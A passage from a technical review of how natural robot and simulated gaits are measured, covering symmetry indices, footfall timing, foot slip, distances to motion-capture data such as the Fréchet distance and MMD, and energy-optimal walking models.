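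A joint angle's symmetry index also depends on which posture counts as zero degrees. In *Comparison of different symmetry indices for the quantification of dynamic joint angles*, Siebers, Alrawashdeh and colleagues (2021) set the zero while each participant stood upright with straight knees. Ankles at 5 and 6 degrees have an index of 0.18. If the zero is moved so that the same ankles read 25 and 26 degrees, the index falls to 0.04. Small angles may also explain a result in *A Comparative Analysis of Symmetry Indices for Spatiotemporal Gait Features*, which compares five formulas on people with early Parkinson's disease. The formulas gave similar results for most stride features, but foot angle had the poorest symmetry and varied the most.

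### Peaks, averages and whole curves

Even for a well-behaved quantity, a symmetry index depends on how much of the stride it uses. Suppose both knees swing through 60 degrees in the same smooth wave, but the right one is a tenth of a stride late. Their peak and average angles are equal, so an index computed from either is 0. Comparing the angles at every moment, after allowing for the half stride that normally separates the legs, gives an average difference of about 12 degrees, or 20% of the range.

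To compare whole curves without dividing by something near zero, researchers divide by the range of motion instead. With the half-stride shift, the measure is

$$A=\frac1T\int_0^T\frac{\left|x_R(t)-x_L(t+T/2)\right|}{\tfrac12\left(\text{range}\,x_R+\text{range}\,x_L\right)}\,dt$$

where $T$ is the stride time and $x$ the joint angle. Clinical studies often line the curves up differently, by starting each leg's stride at the landing of its own foot. This makes the shapes easy to compare but discards the timing between the legs.

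Siebers and colleagues also test a variant that rescales each side by its own smallest and largest angle before comparing them. This removes the zero crossings, but it also removes differences in how far each side moves. If the left knee bends by 60 degrees and the right by only 30, with the same timing, the rescaled curves are identical and the index is zero. The range-based formula gives 67% at the moment of peak bending. Rescaling also hides a constant offset, such as one knee staying 10 degrees more bent than the other throughout the stride.

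Abdolhosseini and colleagues show that two reasonable measures of symmetry can disagree about the same learned gaits. One applies the symmetry index to each leg's total torque, and the other compares the joints' positions and speeds over the whole stride. For a simulated humanoid, a network built to treat left and right alike scored worse than an ordinary network on the torque index (10.6% against 6.4%) but far better on the joint comparison (0.58 against 2.16), where lower is better on both. The researchers consider the torque index misleading in some circumstances, because a large torque at the right hip can cancel out a large torque at the left knee, and because the sum loses the direction of each torque.

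### Symmetric gaits that nobody would call walking

A figure that hops forward on both feet, moving its legs in unison, has the same stance times, peak angles and torques in both legs. Its symmetry index is therefore 0 for each of these measures, and its stance-time ratio is 1. Its joint curves also match, whether the legs are compared at the same instant or each leg's stride is timed from its own landing.

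Shifting one curve by half a stride reveals the hop. If both knees swing through 60 degrees in a smooth wave, the curves differ by an average of 38 degrees after the shift, so $A$ is 0.64. The shift has to be fixed in advance. The curve score of Abdolhosseini and colleagues uses whichever shift gives the best match, which for a hopping figure is no shift, so the score is perfect again. A fixed shift can also fail if the program takes the stride time from a clock. If a figure hops twice per clock cycle, it completes one hop in half a cycle, so the shifted curves coincide.

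Learned controllers can hop on both feet instead of walking. Choi and colleagues saw repeated two-footed hopping early in training when they commanded the robot to walk backwards, and added a penalty for having both feet in the air. Abdolhosseini and colleagues explain how a preference for symmetry can cause hopping. If a policy treats left and right alike and the body starts in a symmetric pose, both legs receive the same command, so every later pose is symmetric too. Starting from slightly random poses usually solved the problem, though some of their simulated characters still learned to hop.

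A shuffling gait can pass even the half-stride test. If a robot walks with stiff knees and 10-centimetre steps, and its right leg repeats exactly what its left leg did half a stride earlier, the two terms in the numerator of $A$ are equal at every moment and the score is 0. A deep crouch or a goose step with the same repetition also scores 0. So does a gait with a tremor in both knees at ten cycles a second, if the stride lasts one second, because half a stride then contains exactly five tremor cycles.

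Some good gaits score poorly on symmetry measures. In a gallop, or a lope on two legs, one foot always leads, and Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that a policy with no preference for either side can still produce such a gait. Walking sideways gives the leading and trailing legs different roles, which may partly explain a result from Choi and colleagues' tests over several directions of travel. Policies trained with a discriminator on human walking clips had a more upright posture and a more natural arm swing than the ordinary policy, but their average stance-time ratio was slightly lower (0.82 against 0.85).

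### How asymmetric healthy people are

Healthy people are not perfectly symmetric. Siebers and colleagues attached motion sensors to the pelvis, legs and feet of healthy adults in their twenties and recorded them as they walked 7 metres. They excluded anyone whose legs differed in length by more than half a centimetre. The average scores of 34 people were:

| Joint | Difference averaged over the stride, relative to range | Largest difference after rescaling each side | Largest difference, relative to the full span of angles |
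|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 6.8% | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| Knee | 6.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Ankle | 12.2% | 16.3% | 22.6% |

Individuals varied widely, with ankle scores ranging from 4% to 40% on the averaged measure. Siebers and colleagues suspect that magnetic interference or loosely attached sensors caused some of the ankle asymmetry.

They conclude that the three measures agree to within 5%, which looks like a mistake because they compared the logarithms of the scores, and a difference between logarithms converts back into a ratio. Their "bias" of 2.17% for the ankle therefore means one measure is typically about 2.17 times the other, as the last row of the table suggests, so a robot's score can't be compared with a human reference value from a different formula.

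Cut-off values are inconsistent too. According to *A New Method of Evaluating the Symmetry of Movement*, scores below 10% are typical of uninjured people, and scores of 15% or more often go with an injury. Many of the healthy ankles above score in that injury range. *Spatio-temporal gait parameters obtained from foot-worn inertial sensors are reliable* treats an index of 100% or more as asymmetric, which means one side is at least three times the other. By that cut-off, the robot with stance times of 0.60 and 0.50 seconds (18%) would count as symmetric by a wide margin.

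Gait symmetry also varies with walking speed. *The influence of horizontal velocity on interlimb symmetry in normal walking* reports forces and timings for 20 able-bodied men at slow, normal and fast speeds. Their gait was highly symmetric overall, but stance time and peak push-off force were less symmetric at the slow speed. A slow robot should therefore be compared with people walking slowly. Healthy walkers don't score zero, so there is little reason to call a robot with an index of 0.02 more natural than one with 0.05.

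### Duty factor and the timing between legs

Contact measures can separate the hop from the walk because they keep track of when each foot lands. The usual picture is a footfall diagram, which has one row per foot, with a bar while the foot is on the ground and a gap while it is in the air. The length of a bar as a share of the stride is the duty factor, $\beta$. Periods when both feet of a biped are down are double support, and periods when neither is down are flight. If $D$ and $F$ are the shares of the stride spent in each, then

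$$\beta_L+\beta_R=1+D-F$$

A person who walks with a duty factor of 0.6 on each side has 20% double support and no flight. A runner with a duty factor of 0.35 has 30% flight and no double support. But the equation fixes only the difference between $D$ and $F$. A figure that hops on both feet with a duty factor of 0.6 has 60% double support and 40% flight, so anyone who looked only at its duty factor would classify it as walking.

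The missing information is the phase offset, the share of a stride by which one foot's cycle lags behind another's. It is 0.5 between the feet in walking and running, and 0 in two-footed hopping. With four legs there are more possibilities. Ding and colleagues specify these offsets for their robot:

| Gait | Left hind | Left front | Right front | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
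| Bound | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half-bound | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Rotary gallop | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A trot and a bound can have the same duty factor, but their feet land in different patterns. In the trot, diagonally opposite feet land together. In the bound, the two hind feet land together and then the two front feet. A half-stride symmetry test would reject the bound because the left and right feet of each pair land together rather than half a stride apart. It would also reject the gallop, whose hind feet land only about a quarter of a stride apart.

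Ding and colleagues check whether the robot performs the gait it was asked for by calculating the share of time each foot is on the ground when it should be in the air, or the reverse, and averaging over the four legs. In simulation at 0.5 metres per second, this mismatch was 0.07. A robot that bounded when told to trot, with a duty factor of 0.5, would always have two feet in the wrong state and score 0.50.

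The score also penalizes harmless delays. When the physical robot bounded or half-bounded, its foot contacts were about 0.1 seconds off schedule, but paired legs stayed in step and the robot remained stable. If every foot lands and lifts 0.1 seconds late in a 0.5-second stride, the mismatch is 0.40, nearly as high as for the wrong gait. Comparing the timing offsets between legs would avoid this, because a delay shared by all legs cancels out.

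### Speed and body size

Duty factor falls as speed rises, so two gaits are comparable only at equivalent speeds. For bodies of different size, equivalent does not mean equal. The usual conversion is the Froude number:

$$\text{Fr}=\frac{v^2}{gL}$$

The Froude number is $v^2/(gL)$, where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the leg length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. In walking, the hip moves in an arc over the standing foot, which requires a downward acceleration of about $v^2/L$. Gravity can supply no more than $g$, so a walker whose Froude number exceeds 1 would leave the ground. People switch to running at a Froude number of about 0.5.

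A Froude number of 0.5 corresponds to 2.1 metres per second for a person with 0.9-metre legs and 1.7 metres per second for a robot with 0.6-metre legs. At 2 metres per second, that robot has a Froude number of 0.68, and one would expect a person at the same Froude number to have a flight phase. Choi and colleagues penalised flight only at commanded speeds below 1 metre per second. Ding and colleagues set the duty factor from the speed divided by $\sqrt{gL}$, which is the square root of the Froude number. Without the random variation they add, their formula gives a duty factor of 0.56 near standstill and 0.28 at a Froude number of 1.

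Two bodies with equal Froude numbers have the same balance between gravity and inertia, but their motors, joints and weight distribution can still differ, so the human value remains a rough guide.

### Foot slip, and what the feet don't reveal

Contact timing alone can't distinguish a planted foot from a sliding one. A robot that skates along with both feet on the floor has equal duty factors of 1 and no flight. Foot slip is the distance a foot slides during stance:

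$$s=\int_{\text{stance}}\lVert v_{\text{foot}}\rVert\,dt$$

where $v_{\text{foot}}$ is the foot's horizontal velocity. A foot that drifts at 0.1 metres per second through a stance of 0.6 seconds slips 6 centimetres.

Calculating foot slip requires the velocity at the point of contact. In a normal step, the heel lifts before the toes, so the ankle moves forward while the toes stay put. Measuring slip at the ankle would count this movement as sliding and favour a flat-footed walk.

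Dragging a foot while it swings forward is a separate fault. Ding and colleagues penalise any force $f$ on a swinging foot by $0.15\,(1-e^{-0.001f})$. A 10-newton scrape incurs a penalty of 0.0015, compared with 0.027 for a standing foot that slides at 0.1 metres per second. This term therefore barely penalises a light scrape, and they rely on another term to make the robot lift its feet.

A footfall diagram does not describe the trunk, the arms or the path of any joint. A person marching upright, a person creeping in a crouch and a person walking with both arms overhead can all have the same foot contacts. The diagram also may not distinguish direction, because walking backwards can produce the same duty factors and offsets as walking forwards. Some of the early humanoids that travelled backwards could therefore have passed a contact test.

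### How software decides that a foot is down

A simulator computes the force under each foot, but someone has to choose the force above which the foot counts as touching the ground. Suppose a 33-kilogram robot weighs 324 newtons, and the force on a foot rises steadily to that weight in the 0.1 seconds after landing and falls steadily to zero in the 0.1 seconds before lift-off. With a threshold of 50 newtons, the program registers the landing 15 milliseconds late and the lift-off 15 milliseconds early. In a one-second stride, this lowers the measured duty factor from 0.52 to 0.49, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the walk is classified as a run.

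A threshold near zero has the opposite problem, because it registers every bounce. Suppose the right foot lands, loses contact after 0.05 seconds, regains it 0.01 seconds later, and then stays down for another 0.54 seconds. Its 0.60-second stance is counted as two stances that average just under 0.30 seconds. If the left foot has a clean stance of 0.60 seconds, the stance-time ratio falls from 1 to 0.49, even though an observer would see no limp.

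Filters that remove such artefacts sometimes remove real faults too. In their analysis of joint power, Choi and colleagues discard strides shorter than 0.20 seconds or longer than 1.5 seconds, and those with a duty factor outside 0.30 to 0.95. These limits are sensible for a walking robot, but they would exclude every stride of a robot that trembled from foot to foot, landing on each one six times a second, because its stride time would be 0.17 seconds.

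Many physical robots have no force sensors in their feet, so software infers contact from joint torques and movement. Any error in the inferred landing times carries over into duty factor and symmetry. Slip is even harder to infer. Choi and colleagues estimated how far their robot had walked from its joint angles and motion sensors, assuming without an independent check that the standing foot never slides. If a foot slides back 2 centimetres while the body moves 40 centimetres forward relative to it, the robot advances 38 centimetres but the estimate is 40. The slip doesn't appear in the data, and the calculated cost of transport is 5% too low.

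## Distances between a learned gait and recorded human motion

With motion capture, researchers can compare the movement of the whole body, not just the feet. If a gait is meant to copy a particular recording, they can compare the two frame by frame. Usually there is no such recording, because a policy that walks at a commanded speed isn't copying anyone's stride, so researchers compare a set of its motions with a set of recordings.

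### Matching a single recording

*AMP* (2021), which introduced a method for training simulated characters on motion capture, measures the error in joint positions at time $t$ by

$$e_t=\frac1N\sum_{j}\left\lVert (x_j-x_{\text{root}})-(\hat x_j-\hat x_{\text{root}})\right\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of joint $j$, $x_{\text{root}}$ is the position of the pelvis, hats mark values from the recording, and $N$ is the number of joints. An error of 0.03 metres means the joints are on average 3 centimetres from their recorded positions.

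Subtracting the pelvis position makes a large difference to the measured error. Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, suspect that errors in the pelvis's path otherwise account for most of the total error. Suppose a figure copies the recorded limb movements exactly but travels at 1.05 metres per second instead of 1. After 10 seconds it is half a metre ahead, and its average error over the trial is 25 centimetres. With the pelvis position subtracted, the error is 0. But the figure must be sliding its feet to travel faster with the same limb movements, and the error with the pelvis subtracted does not register this.

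Small differences in tempo also cause large errors. If one walker has a stride of 1 second and the other of 1.1 seconds, they are half a stride apart after 5.5 seconds, so one has the left leg forward while the other has the right. Dynamic time warping corrects for this. It calculates the pose error between every frame of one motion and every frame of the other, then finds the path through this grid, from the first pair of frames to the last, with the smallest total error. The path can't go backwards, but it can stay on one frame of one motion while the other advances. After warping, the walking character in *AMP* was 3.0 centimetres from its recording, compared with 1.8 centimetres for a character trained to follow the recording frame by frame.

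Warping removes timing faults along with harmless differences in tempo. A robot that freezes for half a second in the middle of every stride has an error of 0 if all its poses are in the recording, because the warping path matches all the frozen frames to one recorded frame. A limp that consists only of staying longer on one leg also scores 0. The path still contains the timing differences. *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation* (2024) proposes a measure of how varied the warping paths are, which researchers can compare between real and generated motions.

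### Correlation over the stride

Gait researchers often compare the shapes of two joint curves with the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the human and robot values at point $k$ of the stride, and the bars mark averages over the stride. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* rescales each stride to run from 0 to 100%, averages the strides at each speed, and correlates joint angles, torques and powers. Its combined score gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

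The correlation $r$ doesn't depend on the size of the movement. A human knee bends by about 60 degrees as the leg swings. If a robot's knee bends by only 20 degrees in the same pattern, its deviations from the average are a third as large as a perfect copy's. This reduces the numerator and denominator of $r$ by the same factor, so $r$ is still exactly 1. Adding a constant angle doesn't change $r$ either, so a robot can walk in a permanent crouch and still score 1.

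Timing, on the other hand, affects the score strongly. For a smooth wave that is late by a fraction $\delta$ of a stride, $r=\cos(2\pi\delta)$. The following values assume that the human knee swings through 60 degrees in such a wave, and compare the correlation with the root-mean-square difference in degrees:

| Fault in the robot's knee | Correlation | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|
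| Bends by 20 degrees instead of 60 | 1.00 | 24.5° |
| Stays 30 degrees more bent throughout | 1.00 | 30.0° |
| Right size, but a tenth of a stride late | 0.81 | 13.1° |
| One-degree tremor, ten times a stride | 0.9994 | 0.7° |

The knee that moves late has the lowest correlation with the human recording, although its angles are closer to the human ones than those of the stiff or crouching knee. The root-mean-square difference correctly ranks it ahead of those two. But the knee with a tremor scores well on both measures, so neither can replace a measure of smoothness.

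### The Fréchet distance between sets of motions

To compare two sets of motions, a researcher cuts them into clips and converts each clip into a list of numbers, called features. For each set, $\mu$ is the average of these lists, and the covariance matrix $C$ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Fréchet distance is

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2\,(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

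where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. (The distance is strictly $d$, but papers report $d^2$ under the same name.) As *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, the formula compares normal distributions fitted to the features, and not the distributions of the motions themselves.

Many papers call this measure FID, for Fréchet Inception Distance. Inception is the image-recognition network that supplied the features when researchers first used the measure on pictures. *Think Before You Move* (2025) notes that the motion version contains no image network and describes the usual replacement, a recurrent network trained together with a text network so that a motion and its written description get similar features. The survey *Human Motion Generation* (2023) lists two other sources of features: networks trained to name the action in a clip, and networks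 trained to compress and reconstruct a clip.

Features can also be specific to a robot. *HIPC* (2026) uses a network for the Unitree G1 that takes the positions of 30 body parts over two seconds and returns 512 numbers. Distances computed from these numbers can't be compared with those from any other network. Features calculated by formula can also vary between programs. *TopX* (2026), which generates motion for skeletons of many shapes, uses the average kinetic energy and acceleration of each joint. It notes that two published programs for these features disagree, because the order of operations in one makes the result depend on the joint's position as well.

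The distance can capture only differences that the features preserve. Many action-recognition networks first move the body to a fixed point and turn it to face a fixed direction. *MUGL* (2021) therefore describes scores based on such features as unreliable for motion in which the body travels. With that preprocessing, someone walking across a room and someone making the same movements on the spot have identical features.

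Jitter can also have little effect on the Fréchet distance. *FlowMotion* (2025) compares programs that generate motion from text. One had a Fréchet distance of 0.446 and a jitter score of 577, while another had a distance of 1.507 and a jitter score of 87. The Fréchet distance therefore rates the first program as better, although its motion was more than six times as jittery. These two programs were the outliers in the comparison, so the conflict is probably milder elsewhere. *Progressive Human Motion Generation Based on Text and Few Motion Frames* (2025) reports that the standard network now has difficulty telling real motions from those of recent generators, which makes small differences between good methods hard to interpret.

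### What equal means and spreads can hide

With a single feature, the covariances are ordinary variances, and the formula reduces to

$$d^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is the length of a step, and that the recorded people's steps average 70 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A robot whose steps average 65 centimetres with the same spread scores 25. A robot whose every step is exactly 70 centimetres also scores 25, because its spread is 0. The measure treats perfect regularity as being just as far from human walking as steps that are 5 centimetres too short.

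A more serious problem is that very different distributions can share a mean and a standard deviation. Values split evenly between −1 and +1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as does the standard normal distribution, so the distance between the two is 0. Yet the normal distribution is most concentrated around 0, where the first set has no values. Similarly, suppose the recorded people's step lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 70 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. A robot that always steps 65 centimetres with one leg and 75 with the other is then at a distance of 0 from them, even though it limps, with a symmetry index of 0.14.

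Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any distribution with some spread, there is a different one with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. *FLD+* (2024) gives an example in which four separate clusters together have the same mean and covariance as a single normal distribution. Chen also started from random noise and optimised 512 images only to match the mean and covariance of the features of real photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, while a fresh set of real photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with gaits, but the formula is the same, so a policy trained directly on the Fréchet distance could also score well without moving naturally.

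### Maximum mean discrepancy and classifiers

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual samples instead of averages. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two samples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2)$, which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. The squared discrepancy is

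$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent samples from one set, $y$ and $y'$ from the other, and $\mathbb E$ means the average. If samples resemble their own set more than the other set, the result is positive.

In the earlier example with values at −1 and +1, two random draws are equal half of the time and 2 apart the other half, so with $h=1$ their average similarity is $(1+e^{-2})/2=0.568$. The average is 0.577 for two draws from the standard normal distribution and 0.551 for one draw from each set. The squared discrepancy is $0.568+0.577-1.101$, or about 0.044, so MMD does detect the limp. However, the bandwidth has to suit the data. With $h=10$, almost every pair of samples has a similarity close to 1, and the discrepancy is practically 0.

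The kernel matters too. *Motion Generation* (2025), another survey, describes a version with a polynomial kernel that papers call KID. Chen notes that with the usual cubic kernel, the result is 0 whenever the averages of all products of up to three features match. The averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ are 0, 1 and 0 for both the split values and the standard normal distribution. The two first differ in the average of $x^4$, so this version does not detect the limp, and neither does the Fréchet distance.

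Another approach is to train a classifier to tell recorded human clips from the policy's and measure its accuracy on clips it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the classifier labels every clip correctly. Suppose the robot's two step lengths, 65 and 75 centimetres, each vary by half a centimetre. A rule that assigns every step within 1 centimetre of either length to the robot would be right about 88% of the time, although the Fréchet distance is still nearly 0.

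In principle a classifier can detect any difference between two sets, but it needs enough data to learn the difference. When Chen compared tests on 200 samples from each set of image features, with 2 of the 10 kinds of image missing from one set, a small classifier network detected the difference in 15% of trials and the Fréchet distance in 93%. Motion capture also contains measurement noise that simulated motion doesn't, so a classifier might separate the two with high accuracy even if the gaits were identical. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of a difference. If human and robot step lengths don't overlap, accuracy is 100% whether the gap is a centimetre or half a metre.

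### The order of the frames

If each sample is a single pose, shuffling the frames of a walk or playing it backwards leaves the collection of poses unchanged. The mean, the covariance and the similarities between poses therefore stay the same, so the Fréchet distance, MMD with any kernel and even the best possible classifier cannot distinguish the original walk from the reversed or shuffled version.

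Some papers calculate MMD separately at each time step and then average the results. *Learning Diverse Stochastic Human-Action Generators by Learning Smooth Latent Transitions* (2019) reports both this version and one that treats each sequence as one sample. The per-step version can detect shuffled frames if every clip starts at the same moment of an action. If walking clips start at random moments in the stride, each time step contains the same mixture of poses, and a shuffled walk again scores 0. The whole-sequence version avoids this problem.

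Pairs of successive poses are enough to expose shuffling, because the body jumps from one frame to the next. Reversal is harder to detect, since a reversed walk is as smooth as the original. Kinetic energy and the size of the acceleration are the same forwards and backwards, so the features in *TopX* barely respond to it. *Dancing Stick Figures* (2026) measured the effect with animated figures on video and features from a network trained to recognise actions. Two sets of unaltered videos were 114.7 apart. Altering one of them gave these distances:

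| Change to the videos | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|
| None | 114.7 |
| Reversed | 120.1 |
| First eight frames looped | 418.2 |
| Frames shuffled | 520.7 |
| First frame frozen | 620.8 |

The network analysed whole clips of 64 frames, so the order of the frames was available to it, but reversal hardly changed the features.

Mirroring can also go unnoticed. In *Can Motion-Language Models Ground Structure?*, Tan, Xia and colleagues (2026) swapped left and right in real motion capture and scored the result with a network trained on motions and their descriptions. The usual measures, including distances between sets of motions, barely changed. When they gave the most common network of this kind a motion and two captions that differed only in left and right, it scored the correct caption higher in 46% of cases, which is no better than guessing. A mirrored walk is still a walk, but features that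 barely register which leg did what may also be poor at revealing a limp.

### What the recordings decide

A distance of 0 means that a gait matches the recordings it is compared with, so the content of those recordings matters as much as the formula. One of the datasets used in *AMP* was an 18-second clip of one person walking like a zombie. Measured against that clip, a policy that reproduced it perfectly would have a distance of 0, and an ordinary walk would have a larger distance.

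Comparing a gait with human recordings made at other walking speeds can easily distort its score. Suppose human step lengths have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres across all walking speeds but only 3 centimetres at any one speed. A robot that walks at the average speed, with exactly the step lengths of people at that speed, scores $(10-3)^2=49$ against the whole database. A second robot takes steps 6 centimetres too short, but it gets a better score, $6^2=36$, because its designers compare it with recordings at its own speed.

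*Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* compares robot and human walking at 28 matched speeds between 0.5 and 1.85 metres per second. Its human data come from 22 able-bodied adults with an average age of 21, so an older person's ordinary walk might also differ from them. The people walked on a treadmill, where they could hold each speed exactly, while the robot walked on the floor because it drifted sideways without visual feedback. Terrain also affects the distance. A robot that lifts its feet high because it was trained on rubble will be far from recordings of level walking, even if people lift their feet the same way on rubble.

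Recordings used in training also limit what the policy can do. In *AMP*, characters trained with only walking clips never ran and could not reach the higher target speeds, while those trained with only running clips could not slow down to the lower ones.

Converting the recordings to the robot's body, known as retargeting, introduces errors. If it leaves the reference feet floating 2 centimetres above the floor, a fault that Guo and colleagues list, the metric penalises a robot for planting its feet properly. Choi and colleagues object more generally that even close agreement in movement does not imply similar work by the motors.

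For some robots, no gait has a distance of 0. The G1 has no toe joint, so a measure that included the toes could never reach zero, and *Biomechanical Comparisons* leaves them out. Leg length can also prevent an exact match. Suppose a robot with 0.6-metre legs uses the same joint angles as a person with 0.9-metre legs, so its steps are two-thirds as long. To walk at the same Froude number, it must step $\sqrt{0.9/0.6}$, or 1.22, times as often, and its joints turn 22% faster than the person's. If it keeps the person's rhythm, the joint speeds match, but its Froude number is a third lower. *AMP* acknowledges that recorded transitions from one pose to the next may be physically impossible for another body. The lowest distance a robot can reach is usually unknown, so it is risky to rank robots with different bodies by their distance from human motion. *HIPC* partly separates the causes by reporting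 one distance for the motion its planner proposes and another for the motion the robot carries out.

### Sample size

The Fréchet distance between two samples drawn from the same set of motions is above 0 because their averages differ by chance. If each sample contains $n$ clips with $p$ features of variance 1, the difference in means adds about $2p/n$. For 512 features, that is about 10 with 100 clips and about 1 with 1,000. Errors in the covariances add more. In one of Chen's experiments, the distance between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images in each to 1.99 with 25,000. A policy tested on fewer clips will therefore get a larger distance from human motion, even if it walks in the same way.

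*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the right Fréchet distance on average for all distributions. Such a formula does exist for MMD, which is one reason to prefer MMD when recordings are scarce.

Small samples can reverse a ranking. Chen found that with 200 samples, the Fréchet distance correctly ranked a severe loss of variety as worse than a mild one in only 27 of 100 comparisons. This matters for learned gaits because they probably vary less than the walking of several different people. A hundred strides by one policy at one speed are also nearly identical, so they contain much less information than strides by a hundred people.

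A program can get an excellent score by replaying its training recordings, without having learned anything it could apply elsewhere, so *Implicit Neural Representations for Variable Length Human Motion Generation* (2022) adds a separate measure to detect such copying.

### Why a set-level distance can't judge one stride

The standard deviation of a single step is 0, so a step of length $x$ scores $(x-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$ in the one-feature formula. In the earlier example, even a step of the average length, 70 centimetres, scores 25. Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every step, the scores differ only by how far each step is from the average. Voas and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings, but tested the Fréchet distance only on whole models because it needs a large sample.

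A set can also score well even if some of its strides are bad. Suppose a robot walks with the human distribution of step lengths but stumbles on one step in a hundred, and that step is only 20 centimetres long. Its average falls to 69.5 centimetres and its standard deviation rises to 7.0, so it scores about 4.4, which is better than the 25 scored by the robot that never stumbles and always steps exactly 70 centimetres. To find the stumble, a researcher needs a measure that scores individual motions, such as the statistical models of Ren and colleagues or the distance to the nearest recording.

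### Why the training discriminator is not an independent test

A discriminator does score individual movements, and after adversarial training one is already available. In *AMP*, the discriminator receives the features of two successive poses, and training pushes its output $D$ towards 1 for recordings and −1 for the policy. The policy's reward for style is

$$r=\max\left[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

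If the policy reproduced the recordings perfectly, the discriminator's best output would be 0 everywhere, and the reward would be 0.75. A discriminator that had learned nothing would also output 0, so a reward of 0.75 can mean either an excellent gait or a poor discriminator. Each discriminator also learns from its own policy's movements, so scores from two training runs are not on the same scale.

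The more basic problem is that the policy is optimized throughout training to produce movements that this particular network accepts. One character trained to do a front flip using only the discriminator's reward ended up shuffling forwards to avoid falling. When the researchers removed joint and body velocities from the discriminator's input, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground instead. A discriminator that receives one brief transition at a time can also fail to detect a lack of variety. *A Survey on Human Interaction Motion Generation* (Sui, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes this lack of variety as a common failure of adversarial training, in which the generator produces only a small subset of the possible motions. Each transition may look genuine even if the policy repeats the same stride forever, but the Fréchet distance would reflect the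 missing variety.

*AMP* used the time-warped joint error for evaluation instead of the discriminator's score. By that measure, the failed front flip was 42.5 centimetres from its recording, compared with 3.0 centimetres for the walk. A classifier could be a fairer test if researchers trained it from scratch after the policy was finished, on recordings that neither the policy nor the first discriminator had used.

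## Which objectives reproduce human walking in simulation

Unlike a distance to motion capture, the cost of transport can be calculated without recordings of people. But it can serve as a standard of naturalness only if people walk in roughly the most economical way their bodies allow. Researchers can test this in simulation by building a model of the human body, having a computer search for the gait that minimises energy or some other objective, and comparing the result with real people. The search doesn't copy recorded motion, so any resemblance comes from the objective, the body model, the controller and the limits that the researchers impose.

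### Walking and running from minimal work

*Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running* (Srinivasan and Ruina, 2006) models the body as a point mass on two weightless, telescoping legs. The legs have no springs, and only one foot touches the ground at a time. The optimization minimizes the positive work the legs do per unit of weight and distance, over all patterns of leg force that repeat from step to step.

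Without further limits, this objective has no sensible minimum. Its value approaches zero if the legs grow very long (the walker then rolls like a spoked wheel), if the steps become tiny, or if the walker slows until it balances indefinitely on one straight leg. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore fixed the maximum leg length, the step length and the speed before each search.

Within those limits, the cheapest gait at low speed is a walk in which the body vaults over a straight leg. At high speed it is a run in which the body bounces from one flight phase to the next. For short steps, the formulas for the costs reduce to

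$$C_{\text{walk}}\approx\frac{DV^2}{8},\qquad C_{\text{level}}\approx\frac{D}{8},\qquad C_{\text{run}}\approx\frac{D}{8V^2}$$

where $D$ is the step length divided by the leg length, $V$ is the square root of the Froude number, and "level" means a gait that carries the body at constant height. (The walking cost is a quarter of the landing loss calculated earlier for rigid legs, because here the trailing leg pushes off just before the other one lands.) A person with 0.9-metre legs who travels at 1.5 metres per second has a $V$ of 0.5. Walking then takes a quarter of the work of the level gait and a sixteenth of the work of running. Above $V=1$ the order reverses and running is cheapest.

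In this model, the level gait is by far the smoothest, but it never uses the least energy. The walk and run that use the least energy do all their work in instantaneous pushes, so their jerk is infinite.

In the model, walking stops being optimal at a lower speed when steps are longer. People switch to running at a $V$ of about 0.65, with steps nearly as long as their legs, which is close to the model's boundary. This agreement is impressive for a model with no adjustable parameters. But at intermediate speeds the model's optimal gait is a "pendular run", in which the body vaults over a straight leg and then leaves the ground. People seldom move like that, though *Inverted pendular running* (2010) reports the gait in birds.

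Minimising work alone also produces unrealistic ground forces. Rebula and Kuo (2015), in *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion*, note that it reproduces the two force peaks of a walking step and the single peak in running, but makes them far too high and abrupt. They tried adding many different force penalties to the objective. Penalising the size of the force did not help, but penalising how fast it changes, together with work, gave smooth forces that matched human walking with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

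### Comparing objectives on a body with muscles

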